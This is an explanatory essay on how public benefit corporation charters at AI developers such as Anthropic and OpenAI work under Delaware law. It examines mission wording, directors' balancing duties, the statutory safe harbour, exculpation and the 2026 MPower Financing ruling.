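# Public benefit corporation charters at AI companies: what they require, who can enforce them, and whether they have bound directors

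## What is a public benefit corporation, and why do AI developers use the form?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter, its founding legal document, names a public benefit as one of the company's purposes. Directors must weigh that benefit alongside the owners' financial interests and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has offered the form since 2013.

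Two leading AI developers are now public benefit corporations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October so that it could sell shares to the public. OpenAI Group PBC, which makes ChatGPT, has the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) "benefits all of humanity", according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

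### Directors and the people they answer to

A corporation is a legal person, separate from its investors, that can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Its charter, which Delaware lawyers call the certificate of incorporation, sets out the company's purpose and the rights each kind of share carries. Stockholders put in money and get shares, but a board of directors runs the company, mostly by choosing the chief executive and deciding the largest matters. Because directors are in charge of other people's money, they owe fiduciary duties. They must inform themselves properly before they decide, and they must put the interests of the corporation and its stockholders ahead of their own.

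Stockholders can hold directors to this because they elect them and may remove or sue them. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares, so directors gain when stockholders do. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors when it explains why the company wanted something different. A customer injured by a product can sue the company for the injury, but cannot sue its directors for running the company badly.

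In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a stockholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, argued that because most investors hold shares in many companies, directors who serve "stockholders" should manage Meta for the good of the whole economy. Laster (2024), a judge of Delaware's specialist court for corporate disputes, the Court of Chancery, rejected this argument. He held that directors owe their duties to the stockholders of their own company, as investors in that company. He acknowledged that this rule can benefit stockholders while harming others, an effect economists call an externality. For example, if a factory can save money by polluting and no law makes it pay for the damage, its owners keep the savings while its neighbours breathe the smoke. But Laster also noted that the rule is a default, and that Delaware lets a company's founders tailor directors' duties in the charter.

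The default rule requires directors to maximise value over the long term, so they don't have to put next quarter's profit first. Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta* explains that a wide range of considerations can bear on long-term value. Courts also presume, under the business judgment rule, that informed directors with no personal stake in a decision acted properly. An ordinary board that holds back a risky product can reason that a scandal would cost more than the delay, and a court will rarely question that judgment.

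This leeway has limits. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery ruled against the controlling directors of craigslist, the classified-advertising site. They had set up a takeover defence against eBay, a minority stockholder, to protect a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted from the ruling in Skadden's *The eBay Decision*, 2010). The *Revlon* rule, from a 1986 case, also requires directors who sell control of an ordinary company to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

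How much *eBay* forbids is debatable. Boatright (2017) argues in *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* that the result depended on unusual features of the case, which craigslist and companies like it could have avoided. On that reading, a board gets into legal trouble mainly by announcing that it does not care about stockholders' financial interests. Founders who sometimes want to be able to say something close to that have a reason to consider another corporate form.

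### Where the form came from

The campaign for a benefit corporation statute came from B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies businesses for their social and environmental conduct. By 2010 it had certified more than 300 companies, but certification did not change what their directors owed stockholders, so B Lab helped to draft a statute. Maryland became the first state to adopt one on 13 April 2010, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Maryland's Benefit Corporation* (2010). A company there could amend its charter to become a "benefit corporation", which gave its directors legal backing to consider employees, customers, the community and the environment. In an interview for Capital News Service's *Maryland Legalizes Socially Conscious Businesses* (2010), B Lab's co-founder Jay Coen Gilbert described the gain for a business leader as "the protection to run the business in the way they choose". He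 was describing freedom for managers, whereas companies sometimes present the same form as a promise to the public.

Delaware became the nineteenth state to adopt benefit corporation legislation when its governor signed the law on 17 July 2013. The law took effect on 1 August, according to Foley Hoag's *Delaware Enacts Benefit Corporation Legislation* (2013). Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the charter of a PBC must state in its heading that the company is one, and must identify at least one specific public benefit. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders in their role as stockholders. The statute's examples include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects, so almost any respectable aim seems to qualify. In other respects a PBC is an ordinary Delaware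 corporation. Roughly 20 listed companies and thousands of private ones used the model by October 2025, according to Empower's *OpenAI restructuring puts spotlight on public benefit corporations* (2025).

People often confuse the PBC with the "B Corp", a private certification somewhat like a Fair Trade label for a whole company. Whiteford's *Maryland's New Benefit Corporations Law* (2010) notes that "B Corp" is a trademark of B Lab. A business can be certified without being a PBC, and a PBC does not have to apply for certification. Delaware lets a PBC's charter or bylaws require outside certification, but state law does not require it.

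A PBC differs more from a nonprofit. Nobody holds shares in a nonprofit or has a claim to its profits, and a state attorney general, rather than stockholders, oversees its charitable assets. A PBC has stockholders who expect a return, its directors owe them duties, and it gets no special tax breaks. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC and held 26% of its shares when the present structure began in October 2025. Because the parent is a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could examine OpenAI's restructuring plan, which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes. Anthropic has no charitable parent, so no attorney general oversees its mission in the same way.

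### The AI developers that chose it

Few AI companies use the form. Idris's *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure* found that only four of 96 American generative AI startups were nonprofits or benefit corporations of any kind. Most larger developers don't use the form either. Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are all ordinary for-profit businesses or parts of them, according to *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

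Some AI developers have adopted the form and later dropped it. Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX now owns, became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". It gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing the change and was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute. aspadari's *Bcorps B Boomin* lists Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, among companies that are or once were PBCs.

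Anthropic's stated reason is the externality problem that Laster described, on a larger scale. Workers, customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct harms them. The general public has no contract with an AI developer through which to bargain, though it may bear the worst of the harm. Anthropic expects AI to produce externalities of unprecedented size, from national security risks to threats to humanity as a whole, and thinks laws and norms have not caught up. PBC status gives its board "legal latitude" to consider such effects when deciding, for example, whether to deploy a system. The founders also wanted to keep the company attractive to investors, because they believed it could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by the company's outside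 lawyers, presents the PBC as the first step in a design meant to serve both aims.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns. By the end of 2024 it wanted far more capital than it had once imagined, and investors at that scale asked for conventional shares and "less structural bespokeness", according to OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*. A PBC could issue ordinary stock and still keep the mission in its charter. Adopting the form therefore moved OpenAI much closer to an ordinary company, whereas it had moved Anthropic somewhat away from one.

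Outsiders usually explain the choice more plainly, saying that the form lets directors turn down money without losing a lawsuit over it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter to illustrate the point in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square, in Gadinis's view they would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a PBC could have considered the public square as well as the price.

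The example is well chosen because it involves a sale of control, where directors of an ordinary corporation have the least discretion. The protection adds less to everyday decisions than its admirers suggest, because courts seldom second-guess an ordinary board that can connect its choice to long-run value. It matters most when the board can't make that connection. That might be the case if an AI developer permanently withdrew its best-selling model because it thought the model was dangerous to people who would never be its customers.

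Stockholders generally dislike the public benefit corporation form because it shifts power to the board, ABC News reports. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggests that some buyers could value Anthropic's shares at a discount because of the form.

### Permission and obligation

Public discussion of AI companies tends to confuse what a PBC's directors may do, which this section has covered so far, with what they must do. Permission to pursue a mission lets directors give up profit for it without breaking the law, while an obligation makes it unlawful for them to neglect it. Permission is enough as long as the people in charge care about the mission, but the public needs an obligation in case they stop caring or are replaced by people who don't.

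The companies' own descriptions are inconsistent about whether the law permits them to pursue a mission or requires them to. Anthropic's account of its trust says that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance the mission against stockholders' interests, but its 2026 prospectus says that the company must do so. OpenAI goes further and writes that its for-profit company, unlike a conventional one, has to advance its mission. The statute's text supports Anthropic's prospectus. The Delaware Code provides that the board "shall" manage the company in a way that balances the three sets of interests, and the law firm Wachtell Lipton concludes that directors "can and must" do so (*Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

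Directors must balance the public benefit against other interests, but *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a guide for practising lawyers, makes clear that the public benefit has no priority over those interests (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020). A board that carefully weighs humanity's benefit against revenue and chooses revenue may have met the statute's requirements. Anthropic conceded that the form leaves directors accountable only to stockholders, and gave this as its reason for adding a trust with power to elect directors.

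The wording of the missions loosens the obligation further. "Benefit all of humanity" is an open-ended mandate, meaning that it names a broad goal and lets the board decide what serves it. The board can claim to serve the mission whether it releases a model because people need its benefits soon or withholds it because people need protection from it. By contrast, an outsider can check whether a company obeyed an order to release no model that has failed a particular test.

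Such a mandate might still bind directors, since some charities and public agencies do follow broad instructions. At the AI companies, that depends first on who can enforce an open-ended mandate, and against whom. It is also unclear whether one has ever bound directors, meaning that they gave up something valuable they would otherwise have taken. The evidence is hard to interpret because Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success mostly align, and when they do, a board pursuing its mission makes the same decisions as a board pursuing profit.

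## What do the AI companies' mission phrases commit them to?

In its prospectus, Anthropic gives its mission as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", carried out "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI Group PBC's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The nonprofit that controls it has the same mission, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed during its restructuring, requires the two missions to match. Directors of both companies have to weigh these missions against stockholders' financial interests.

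### Is a benefit to humanity "specific"?

Section 362 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's charter to identify "one or more specific public benefits to be promoted by the corporation". The model law that many other states copied requires a "general public benefit", meaning a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole. xAI used almost those words when it was a Nevada benefit corporation. Delaware's use of "specific" suggests its legislators wanted something narrower than the good of society at large.

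On that reading both missions look doubtful, because they name everyone as the beneficiary and don't limit the kind of benefit. But each mission is tied to one technology, so OpenAI could not switch to planting forests and claim to be pursuing its mission, however much good that did. The statute's broad definition of a public benefit would also easily cover either mission.

No court appears to have ruled on how specific a purpose must be. The Court of Chancery issued its first decision on PBCs only in July 2026, according to Simmerman and colleagues, and that case concerned directors' duties in a financing. Delaware's PBC provisions contain no penalty for a vague purpose. They require the board to report to stockholders on the company's progress at least every two years, but the board chooses the objectives and standards for that report. A vague purpose is more likely to cause problems in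 a dispute over a decision, when a judge has to work out what the mission required. Wachtell Lipton, in its memorandum on CLS Blue Sky Blog, advises PBC directors to identify their company's purpose "with clarity".

### The phrases, word by word

OpenAI's mission, to "ensure" that AGI benefits everyone, describes an outcome that the company could pursue without building AGI itself. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, quotes the remark in its case against the restructuring. OpenAI could in principle close its laboratories, help other developers with safety and still be pursuing its mission. Anthropic's directors would find that harder to justify, because their company's stated purpose is an activity, developing and maintaining advanced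 AI. They could slow down, or stop training new models and maintain the existing ones, but they could not leave AI altogether without abandoning that purpose.

The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People can disagree about when a system meets that definition, and about whether the mission applies to anything that doesn't. On a narrow reading, the mission does not cover a chatbot that harms teenagers unless the chatbot counts as AGI. It seems more natural to treat today's products as steps towards AGI, since otherwise the mission would give directors nothing to do until AGI arrived. California's attorney general did not rely on that reading, and the memorandum separately commits OpenAI to reducing risks to teenagers from both AI and AGI. Anthropic's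 phrase "advanced AI" has no such threshold and plainly covers the models the company already sells.

**Benefit.** A benefit is an improvement over some alternative, and neither mission specifies the alternative. A board can compare releasing a model with a world that never gets it, or with one where a competitor releases something similar next month. By the second comparison, even a fairly harmful product is a benefit if it displaces a worse one. Preventing harm also qualifies, because the statute counts a reduction of negative effects as a public benefit. The word does exclude a release that the directors themselves expect to do more harm than good, but directors seldom expect that of their own product. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" might not even ask the right questions about how to measure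 public benefit.

The OpenAI Charter supports reading "**all**" in the company's mission as something between a requirement that every person gain and a requirement that total gains exceed total losses. Almost no product would meet the first requirement, since a coding model that helps millions of people may still put some programmers out of work. Under the second, the word "all" would add nothing. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to distribute benefits broadly and to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Most clearly, then, OpenAI could not help a small group seize control of a country or reserve AGI for its investors' private use. Anthropic's mission lacks the word "all", so its board has more freedom to accept a benefit that is large but uneven.

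**Humanity** includes people who will never be customers and presumably people not yet born. A board therefore can't treat its users, or one country's citizens, as the only people who count, though it can usually get around this by arguing that a strong position for its own country is good for the world.

**Long-term.** Only Anthropic's mission has a time horizon, and it did not have one at first. Willison (2026), a software developer, reports from copies of the company's Delaware filings that its 2021 charter used the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". "Long-term" rules out accepting a serious and lasting danger for the sake of next year's sales, or even next year's cures. How much weight today's patients get depends on how long the term is. They count for much more over ten years than if the term includes all future generations, in which case a tiny reduction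 in the chance of human extinction could outweigh almost any benefit to people now alive.

**"Responsible"** describes how Anthropic should work, so an outsider might try to check it, for instance by comparing the company's safety testing with other developers'. It would rule out selling a powerful, untested model. But section 362 already requires every PBC to "operate in a responsible and sustainable manner", so the word may add little to what the law requires. If responsible conduct means normal industry practice, Anthropic and a handful of competitors set the standard themselves. Anthropic omits the word when it paraphrases the mission in its account of its trust.

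### A decision about a release

Suppose an AI company has a new model that is much better than any on the market at diagnosing disease and writing code. Its coding skill also lets it find security holes in software. The company's testers don't yet know how much it would help an unskilled criminal attack a hospital or a water company. The directors can release it now or wait six months, which would give testers time to finish and software makers time to fix the holes.

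A director who wants to release the model now can argue that delay would harm sick people. If the model would prevent 1,000 deaths a month (an invented figure), a six-month delay would result in 6,000 preventable deaths. The director can also argue that people who defend computer systems need the model. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, writes in *Our principles* that as models get better at hacking, people must quickly use them to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He also favours "iterative deployment", in which society gets used to AI by experiencing each successive level of capability in practice. He recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and calls that worry "misplaced".

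The same director can argue that developers that fall behind lose influence over how the technology turns out. The OpenAI Charter says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) finds a similar argument in Anthropic's prospectus. He reads it as saying that the company won't slow frontier development on its own and will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. On this view, staying competitive is part of working for the long-term benefit of humanity.

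A director who wants to wait can cite the same documents. The OpenAI Charter warns of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Altman's principles call for "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic tells prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After a six-month delay, most of the medical benefit would still arrive, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. The model would also help paying customers first, while hospitals with old software and no security staff would be the easiest targets, which is hard to reconcile with benefiting "all".

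Suppose a board wants to save as many lives as it can and is deciding whether to delay a model by six months. If the model would save 1,000 lives a month and a disaster would kill ten million people, the board should wait only if the delay lowers the probability of that disaster by more than 0.06 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that finely, so directors who agree about everything they can measure may still vote differently.

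Competition doesn't settle the matter either. If a rival will release an equally capable model in two months, a six-month delay deprives patients of two months of help instead of six. But the delay prevents fewer attacks, because criminals can soon use the rival's model. Neither mission requires directors to count expected lives, so they might decide that they must not knowingly endanger bystanders, whatever the total.

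The directors could therefore vote either way under either mission and honestly explain the vote in the mission's own terms. The phrases mostly rule out bad reasons, such as indifference to people who aren't customers. Forbidding the board to think about profit, as OpenAI's charter does for safety and security issues, wouldn't help much, because nearly all the arguments above are already about what is good for humanity.

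### Narrower purposes

The mission of MPower Financing, the lender in the July 2026 case, is to give international students access to finance for higher education. A stockholder could count the students it lends to, and would notice if it moved into home mortgages. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* became a PBC in 2016, and its purpose is journalism that serves its local communities, according to Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University. Closing the newsroom would plainly defeat that purpose.

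Purposes also vary among publicly traded PBCs. Lemonade's is to sell insurance with charitable giving as a core feature, so investors can check whether it still gives money away. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, promises to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs where it operates. That is vaguer than Lemonade's purpose but much narrower than the benefit of humanity.

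A narrow purpose still leaves decisions to the board. MPower could lend to more students at higher interest rates or to fewer at lower ones, and either choice could fit its mission. But any disagreement stays within student finance, where people know roughly what to measure. At an AI developer, the discussion can include almost any effect on anyone.

### How OpenAI's wording changed, and which versions bind

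Under OpenAI's original certificate, from December 2015, the nonprofit's specific purpose was to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public", according to the copy attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). It would also seek to make the technology open source "when applicable". The certificate didn't mention AGI or humanity, but by April 2020 OpenAI had amended it to its present wording about AGI and all of humanity.

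The OpenAI Charter came between those two versions and contains the most demanding promise the company has made. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to agreements in each case. Unlike the mission, this promise, usually called the stop-and-assist commitment, would require a specific action that involves a great sacrifice for OpenAI. But OpenAI would still judge whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to succeeding.

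The word "safely" has attracted more attention. OpenAI's nonprofit describes its mission in its annual tax return, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024. In the early returns, the mission included helping the world build "safe AI technology". The return for 2022 added that AI should "safely" benefit humanity, and the return for 2023 kept the word. The return for 2024 cut the statement down to the sentence about AGI and all of humanity, dropping both "safely" and a phrase that had been there from the start, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

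Ebrahim argues that these deletions show OpenAI putting profit ahead of safety, and that the boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it explicitly. The deletions are weak evidence of a change in priorities, because the certificate had lacked the word since at least 2020 and the 2024 return brought the tax description into line with the legal text. His point about accountability is stronger. OpenAI has sometimes included safety when describing the mission. Its *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract for an affiliated company, refers to "safe artificial general intelligence". Delaware's attorney general likewise describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, in an announcement on Delaware News (2025). A judge might well agree that an unsafe technology does not benefit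 humanity.

Even so, having "safely" in the mission could have made a difference to the board with the medical and coding model. A director could then argue that the company may pursue only benefits it can deliver safely, so saving 6,000 lives could not justify an unsafe release. Without the word, safety is one of several considerations that make up "benefit", and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

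The mission in OpenAI Group PBC's charter has the firmest legal force of these texts, because the statute requires directors to balance it against the other interests. The company can't change the mission without written approval from the OpenAI Foundation, which must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before approving a change.

The OpenAI Charter is less secure. The memorandum requires the company to publish it and describes its contents as "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats this requirement as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, but concedes that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate, and it isn't. California could still argue that ignoring the principles breaches the memorandum, and OpenAI could answer that it only promised to publish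 them. The memorandum also doesn't require advance notice of changes to the OpenAI Charter.

The OpenAI Charter's principles used to have a stronger position. The Aestas agreement told investors that the mission and these principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In its 2019 announcement of its first for-profit arm, quoted in Not For Private Gain's open letter, OpenAI said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter first.

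Altman's 2026 principles don't repeat the OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing and assist. He expects periods when OpenAI will "need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" before going further, but he doesn't commit it to stop competing. The Charter remained on OpenAI's website after he published the principles. The principles have no legal force of their own, and he says that OpenAI will change them as it learns more and be open about when and why. The tax authority can use the nonprofit's tax returns to judge whether it deserves its exemption, as Willison points out, but the returns don't set the duties of the for-profit company's directors.

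### Can a purpose this broad hold anyone to account?

Lawyers and economists objected to broad corporate purposes long before PBCs existed. In *For Whom Corporate Managers Are Trustees* (1932), Adolf Berle responded to a proposal that managers should serve the public as well as stockholders. He warned against weakening their duty to stockholders before there was a clear and enforceable set of duties to replace it. In *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991), Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel wrote that a manager told to serve two masters is "answerable to neither". Such a manager can excuse any failure towards one as a service to the other. Michael Jensen added in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that nobody can maximise several things at once without a rule for trading them off.

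The release decision largely supports them. The directors could defend waiting as caution about humanity's future even if the model proved harmless, and they could defend releasing it by pointing to the patients it saved even if criminals used it to shut down hospitals. An ordinary board would also have to guess, and the business judgment rule would usually protect it. But its investors could look at the share price two years later and replace the directors, and there is no comparable figure for the benefit of humanity.

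The share price, however, reflects harm to strangers only when that harm leads to lawsuits, new laws or lost customers. Jensen accepted that maximising a firm's value can fail to serve society when the firm harms others, and thought governments should make rules to deal with this. Anthropic adopted its structure partly because it thinks governments have not yet made adequate rules for AI. If Anthropic is right, a purely financial goal would make directors easier to judge, but the measure would leave out the harm people are most worried about.

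Defenders of a broad purpose also reply that nobody could have written a precise one. Economists call a contract incomplete when the parties can't specify what should happen in every situation that may arise. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that what matters then is who has the right to decide what the contract leaves out.

OpenAI's history supports the claim that precise rules become outdated. If its 2015 certificate had strictly required it to publish all its technology, OpenAI would now have to give everyone models that can help people break into computers. In 2018, the OpenAI Charter predicted that OpenAI would publish less because of safety and security concerns. A strict rule written in 2019 could have been too restrictive, forbidding models as capable as GPT-2, whose dangers Altman now thinks OpenAI overestimated.

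But this reply shows only that someone needs discretion, not that the directors should exercise it unchecked. A charter can specify who decides, and on what evidence, without predicting what the technology will do. In the release example, it could forbid a release until testers with no stake in the company had reported, or give a veto to people who own no shares. Either rule would have been as easy to write in 2015 as it is now. Without such rules, a mission to benefit humanity leaves the choice to the board, and the directors answer for that choice only as far as a court is willing to examine it.

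## What must directors do, and how closely will a court check?

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law states the duty of a PBC's directors in one sentence. Most of the rest of the section protects directors from stockholders who think they have neglected that duty. For thirteen years, it was unclear how a court would reconcile the duty with these protections. On 29 July 2026, the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against three directors of the student lender MPower Financing. The court's opinion is now the best guide to how a judge would treat a complaint against the board of Anthropic or OpenAI.

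### Three interests and no weights

Subsection (a) contains the balancing requirement. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* gives no weights or order of priority to stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. (OpenAI Group's own charter takes money out of the balance on safety and security issues.)

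A board can therefore comply whether it gives most weight to money or to safety. It would break the rule most clearly by ignoring one of the interests entirely.

When a company's mission is narrow, it is easy to tell the second interest (the people its conduct materially affects) from the third (the mission). A student lender's mission concerns students, but its conduct also affects its employees and creditors. An AI developer's mission covers all of humanity, which includes everyone it affects. The second interest still matters because it requires directors to consider particular people. Even if directors believe that humanity gains from a model that puts 50,000 translators out of work, they have to consider the translators separately from the gain to everyone else.

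Ordinary directors can consider people other than stockholders only as a means to long-run profit, whereas PBC directors can care about them for their own sake. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, a case involving a student lender, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) calls the PBC standard "slightly different" from the standard for ordinary directors. That seems to understate the difference in what directors should aim for, but it is a fair description of how much a court will check.

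The text leaves open whether directors must balance interests in every decision or only across their decisions as a whole. Subsection (a) concerns how the board manages the business, while subsection (b) refers to "a decision implicating the balance requirement". If directors need only balance across decisions, an AI developer could defend a risky release by pointing to the safety research that the revenue would fund. Cook did not need to choose between the two readings.

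### The safe harbour

Under subsection (b), directors owe no duty to the people the mission is meant to help or those the company affects. They owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors strike the balance. Subsection (b) also provides that a director "will be deemed to satisfy" those duties if a balancing decision meets three conditions.

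The first is that the decision was informed. The statute doesn't define "informed," but Delaware directors in general must learn "all material information reasonably available to them" before they decide.

The director must also be disinterested, meaning free of a personal stake that could distort the decision. Under Section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not alone create a conflict, unless it would do so at an ordinary corporation. A director whose shares in an AI developer are worth $50 million can therefore vote to release a profitable model and still count as disinterested, even though the shares give that director a strong reason to favour stockholders' financial interests over the other two interests the board must balance.

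Lastly, the decision must be "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is a very low bar, because a decision passes if even one sensible person could have approved it.

None of the three conditions requires the director to have balanced anything. A judge who wants to find out whether the board thought about the mission has to rely on the word "informed" and ask what the directors knew about each interest. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, conclude that the provision works as a business judgment rule in statutory form. They cite a 2014 article by Leo Strine, later Delaware's chief justice, who expected the rule to protect a board's "good faith balancing". Strine assumed that the board would have done some balancing, but the text could also protect a well-informed and disinterested director who knew all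 about the public's interests and gave them no weight.

### Exculpation, or why a failure to balance may cost directors nothing

A board that fails to meet any of the three conditions loses the safe harbour, and a court may then find that the directors breached their duties. Whether they have to pay depends on which duty they breached. The duty of care requires directors to decide carefully, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company first.

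In 1986 Delaware began to let a company's charter free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Delaware corporations can now limit the liability of senior officers*. Under section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code, this protection, known as exculpation, cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of the law or a deal that brought the director an improper personal benefit. If a charter has such a clause, a director owes no damages for approving a ruinous acquisition without reading the papers properly, but may owe them for approving it because the seller offered a bribe.

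Section 365(c) treats a failure to balance as carelessness rather than bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation, unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. The same rule applies to indemnification, where the company pays a director's legal costs. Section 145 of the Delaware Code makes that payment depend on good faith, which a failure to balance doesn't by itself rule out.

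Suppose the directors of an AI developer approve a model after a presentation about revenue and never discuss whom it might hurt. An accident follows, and lawsuits cost the company $500 million. A stockholder sues the directors and persuades a judge that they ignored two of the three interests. The directors still owe no damages if the charter has an exculpation clause and they had no conflict of interest.

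There is a reasonable case for this rule. When a mission is as broad as benefiting humanity, almost any decision will look to somebody like a failure to balance, and few people would join a board if every such accusation put their savings at risk. But the rule is only a default. Founders could add one sentence to the charter that lets a court treat a failure to balance as bad faith, which would give their successors a personal reason to take the mission seriously. *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (Glover and Korn, 2026) advises PBCs to check whether their charters change the default.

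Exculpation also covers only money damages. A court can still issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or stop doing it. National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* makes this point about the similar protection for officers.

### MPower's rescue

MPower has lent international students more than $600 million. In late 2024 it seemed to be on its way to profitability. But its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on 31 January 2025, and it had failed to raise money by selling shares, which it had hoped to sell for more than $20 each.

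Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its common stock. On 20 January they offered $15 million. Ten days later, one day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to convert their existing debt into shares at $2.04 each. The conversion price later rose to $2.25. MPower's last fundraising round, in July 2021, had valued its shares at $15.50 each.

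The $109 million of debt would have converted into about 7 million shares at the 2021 price, but would convert into about 48 million at $2.25. The two firms would then own nearly 85% of the company, and a stockholder who had owned 10% would own about 2%. The 2021 price is a poor guide to the value of a company about to breach its loan terms, so the gap between the two prices doesn't show that the deal was unfair.

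The board approved the terms on 31 January but kept the right to look for a better deal. The two directors Tilden Park had chosen did not vote. In February the board set up a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian, and told Gordian to look for a similar sum with much less dilution. Other investors had from 6 to 15 March to study the company's records and make an offer.

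The company's lawyer recommended a stockholder vote on the deal, and the chief executive agreed. Phillip Riese, who joined the committee, had told the board that any dilutive deal should require stockholder approval. One of Tilden Park's two designees objected to a vote. A group of stockholders offered to raise $20 million themselves, and Gordian turned them down. In mid-March, holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to oppose the deal and ask for a vote.

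The committee approved it on 28 March without one. By then the loan had grown to about $28 million. The two firms also received the right to appoint a majority of the board (seven directors) and a veto over new shares, new debt, mergers, and the hiring and firing of managers.

In August 2025, stockholders with nearly 30% of the common stock sued the three committee members for breach of fiduciary duty, and Tilden Park and King Street for aiding and abetting it. The defendants asked Cook to dismiss the case before anyone had gathered evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they could amount to a legal wrong. Cook concluded that they could not and dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot file an amended complaint.

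### Does a PBC have to take the best price?

All sides seem to have accepted that the deal transferred control of MPower. At an ordinary company, that would have triggered the *Revlon* rule, which requires directors to seek the best price. Cook had to decide how much of the rule applies to a PBC.

Delaware judges distinguish between the standard of conduct, which is what directors should do, and the standard of review, which is the test a court applies afterwards. They have never been consistent about which of the two *Revlon* is. Delaware's Supreme Court has written both that *Revlon* creates no new duty and that there is one *Revlon* duty, to get the best price.

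Cook held that *Revlon*, as a standard of conduct, does not apply to PBC directors. Section 365(a) requires them to weigh two other interests against price, so they can't have a duty to pursue price above all. Even the plaintiffs accepted that a court would have to modify *Revlon* for a PBC. Strine had predicted the result in his 2014 article, explaining that when *Revlon* applies, a board may consider only the money, not which bidder would treat employees, customers or the environment best.

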